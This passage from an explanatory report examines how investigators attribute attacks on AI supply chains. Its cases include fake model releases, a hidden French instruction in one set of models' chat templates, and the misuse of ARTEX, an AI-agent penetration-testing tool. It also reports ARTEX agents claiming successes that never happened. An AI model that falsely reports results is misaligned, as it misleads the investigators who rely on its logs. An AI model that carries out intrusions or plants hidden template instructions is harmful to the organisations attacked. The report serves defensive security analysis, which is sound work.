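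There is much better evidence that the fake release and the six earlier repositories from the account anthfu had the same operator. Both sets of files fetched their commands from the same web page. Whoever controlled that page controlled what both did to their victims, and a criminal would have little reason to give a stranger that control.

The hidden instruction in the Mir2k models' chat templates was in French, so its author may speak French. But people speak French in dozens of countries, and anyone can use a language model to write a sentence in it. One sentence is also too short to show whether a native speaker wrote it or it was translated. French in the attacker's private notes would be stronger evidence, because the attacker would not have meant anyone else to read them.

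Other uploaders may be researchers rather than criminals. Help Net Security reported that one of the two nullifAI models, ballr7, had a name similar to others JFrog had seen before, and that there were signs of researchers behind them, although JFrog had doubts. A bug bounty company could sometimes settle the question by checking whether the uploader had reported the same scanner bypass for a reward. But a bounty account doesn't prove good intentions, since someone using Thomson's name registered DeadCatx3 on one of the best-known bounty sites in June 2025.

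### Whether states are involved

States have attacked suppliers of widely used software that AI companies also use. Russia's foreign intelligence service carried out an attack through SolarWinds. In March 2026 an attacker published malicious versions of axios, an npm package that programs use to exchange data over the web, and Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Microsoft linked Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, to a compromise of customers of ConnectWise, which makes IT management software. These cases are not evidence that the attackers wanted to reach AI, because many kinds of software use axios and ConnectWise serves IT departments across industries.

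There is little public evidence that states attack AI companies themselves, though they have good reason to, because a leading company's weights and research are valuable. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) describes a China-aligned group that impersonated an Anthropic employee and a former White House official to try to steal the logins of AI policy experts, which could reveal what governments are planning. This recent case came close, but the group used Anthropic's name without attacking the company's systems.

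Non-state actors were behind the best-documented intrusions at AI companies. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an intern sabotaged ByteDance's research. Xakep reports that TeamPCP reached OpenAI employees' devices. State attacks could still be common, because many of the experts RAND interviewed said such operations rarely become public.

No government, company or researcher has publicly attributed altered model weights to a state. The closest cases are the Social Design Agency's leaked plans to influence chatbots, which are not known to have affected any model, and DeepSeek-R1's insecure code, which nobody is known to have intended. A state could use a compromised software package to reach a company's training systems, but it would then have to alter a model in a way that survived testing and release. Attributing the axios compromise to North Korea is not evidence that anyone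 has done this.

### One public tool, many attackers

AI agents weaken several of the usual clues at once. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert dated 13 November, describes how ARTEX does this. A developer called Autumn-27 published the tool on GitHub in July 2026 for authorised security tests. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents turn it into commands. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the user connects it to one from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek.

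Autumn-27 withdrew ARTEX on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and a commercial version still circulate. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that both criminals and states use ARTEX, and that the developer denies responsibility for their crimes.

Two unrelated attackers who use ARTEX will leave similar code on their victims' machines. The agents can work through the night, so the hours of activity may not match the attacker's working day. The model writes the scripts and messages, which removes much of the attacker's style. The skill shown in an attack may also come from the tool rather than the attacker. Eriksen told KrebsOnSecurity that language models had greatly narrowed the gap between reading about an attack technique and using it reliably.

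Renting a model creates a new source of evidence, because the company that runs it may have the attacker's payment details and prompts. Attackers have ways around this too. The ARTEX agent that built the fake Llama model reached GPT-5.4 through a reseller, which puts another business between the attacker and OpenAI. According to The Vanguard USA, Amazon found a campaign that stole keys to AI services and used them to pay for the search for more keys. The AI company's billing records would then point to a victim. An attacker who runs an open model on their own hardware leaves no such records with an AI company.

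The table shows how many different attackers investigators have connected with this one tool.

| ARTEX campaign | Who attributed it | Suspected attacker | An attack on an AI supply chain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean financial institutions | CrowdStrike | A Chinese speaker after money | No |
| ConnectWise customers | Microsoft | Storm-0940, aligned with the Chinese state | No, a supply chain attack through an IT company |
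| Financial and cryptocurrency organisations | CERT-In, India's cyber response agency | A group called Crafty Falcon | No |
| Theft of keys to AI services | Amazon | Separate groups with links to China | No, the attackers wanted to use the models |
| Two malicious models on Hugging Face | JFrog | An ARTEX agent with an unknown operator | Yes |

Most known ARTEX attacks therefore did not involve AI supply chains. The FBI lists supply chain compromise as one of several uses of the tool and gives the example of an attempt to tamper with a system for distributing iPhone apps.

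The scale of ARTEX's criminal use is uncertain. The security company Censys found 1,465 ARTEX control panels open to the internet, but Infosecurity Magazine notes that about 650 belonged to two blocks of identically configured machines, leaving roughly 815 that looked distinct. Only 155 of the 1,465 also ran another tool that Censys classes as a threat. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* (2026) calls them all "malicious" but later reports Censys's warning that not all of them were.

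What an official figure counts can also change. The original FBI alert said the ConnectWise attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer environments. The text in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), published six days later, refers to "attempted sign-ins" to the same number. Attempted sign-ins may fail, so the earlier wording could have led readers to count thousands of break-ins that never happened.

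### When agents give their operators away

AI agents also keep detailed records, which careless operators leave exposed. CrowdStrike discovered the South Korean campaign partly because the attacker had left prompts, session histories and ARTEX settings in public folders. According to TechRadar, the folders had been open since mid-August, about seven weeks before CrowdStrike published its findings. Censys found 32 ARTEX machines with public folders, one of which exposed its operator's entire home directory, including the command history.

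The ARTEX models on Hugging Face leaked the agent's own keys and task list, which let JFrog identify the tool. Amazon observed ARTEX agents directly, using decoy machines that recorded them for about a month.

Such records are better evidence of what an operator wanted than of who the operator was. Hugging Face had the logs of the agents that attacked it in July, but nobody named the attacker for five days, until OpenAI recognised the attack as its own test. JFrog could name the tool behind the fake Llama model but not the person who started it.

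Agents' records can also be wrong. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Check Point, another security company, found ARTEX agents running large attacks for a few hundred dollars but sometimes reporting successes that never happened. Amazon couldn't verify what agents reported achieving on systems it did not monitor, IBTimes UK notes. An investigator who trusts an agent's log may therefore list organizations as victims when nobody breached them. Investigators are also adding AI agents. The FBI's cyber strategy includes AI tools that map attackers' servers and support attribution, CyberScoop reports, and those tools could make the same kind of mistake.

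### What investigators and victims gain from speaking or staying silent

A security company gains attention by naming an attacker first. Flare published its research on Thomson as news of the arrests broke, and Larsen told Wired about Google's undercover analyst shortly before presenting his investigation at the security conference LABScon. Publicity doesn't make the findings false, and Marshall said that information from such companies had been "crucial" to the investigation. But police also have reason to praise companies whose help they want again.

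Companies also tend to use their own names for attackers. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking groups and their methods, lists PCPCat, ShellForce, DeadCatx3 and UNC6780 as other names for TeamPCP, so a reader who doesn't know this could mistake one group for five.

The AFP called TeamPCP's operation sophisticated, whereas Eriksen wrote that the group was "not especially sophisticated" and that its strength was in quickly putting public techniques to use. His judgment is more convincing, partly because police benefit when the people they arrest appear formidable, while a company that sells protection has little to gain from calling attackers ordinary. His judgment also fits the fact that a bug exposed the LiteLLM malware within about 70 minutes.

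The AFP more cautiously estimated that the whole campaign had "potentially compromised" over 1,000 organisations and stolen more than 500,000 credentials. CloudSEK's estimate of more than 2,500 organisations, cited by KrebsOnSecurity, was for the LiteLLM attack alone. The two probably used different definitions, and neither has published a list that outsiders could check.

Intelligence agencies and police often know more than they publish, because revealing a source can end their access to it. Google's analyst joined TeamPCP's private chat in March, but the public heard about it only in September. Until then, anyone relying on published evidence would have underestimated the support for Google's statements about the group. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling well-founded official claims from poorly founded ones, and official claims can need correcting, as the FBI's alert about 2,250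 customers did.

Victims have the strongest reasons to stay silent, since admitting a breach can bring lawsuits and drive customers away. Police refused to name any of TeamPCP's victims or the software it had compromised. Such silence makes attribution harder because investigators connect attacks by comparing evidence from many victims, and a server address in one company's logs may seem insignificant until it turns up in another's. A company that found a backdoor in its own released model would face an even harder choice, since disclosing it would cast doubt on every copy its customers were running.
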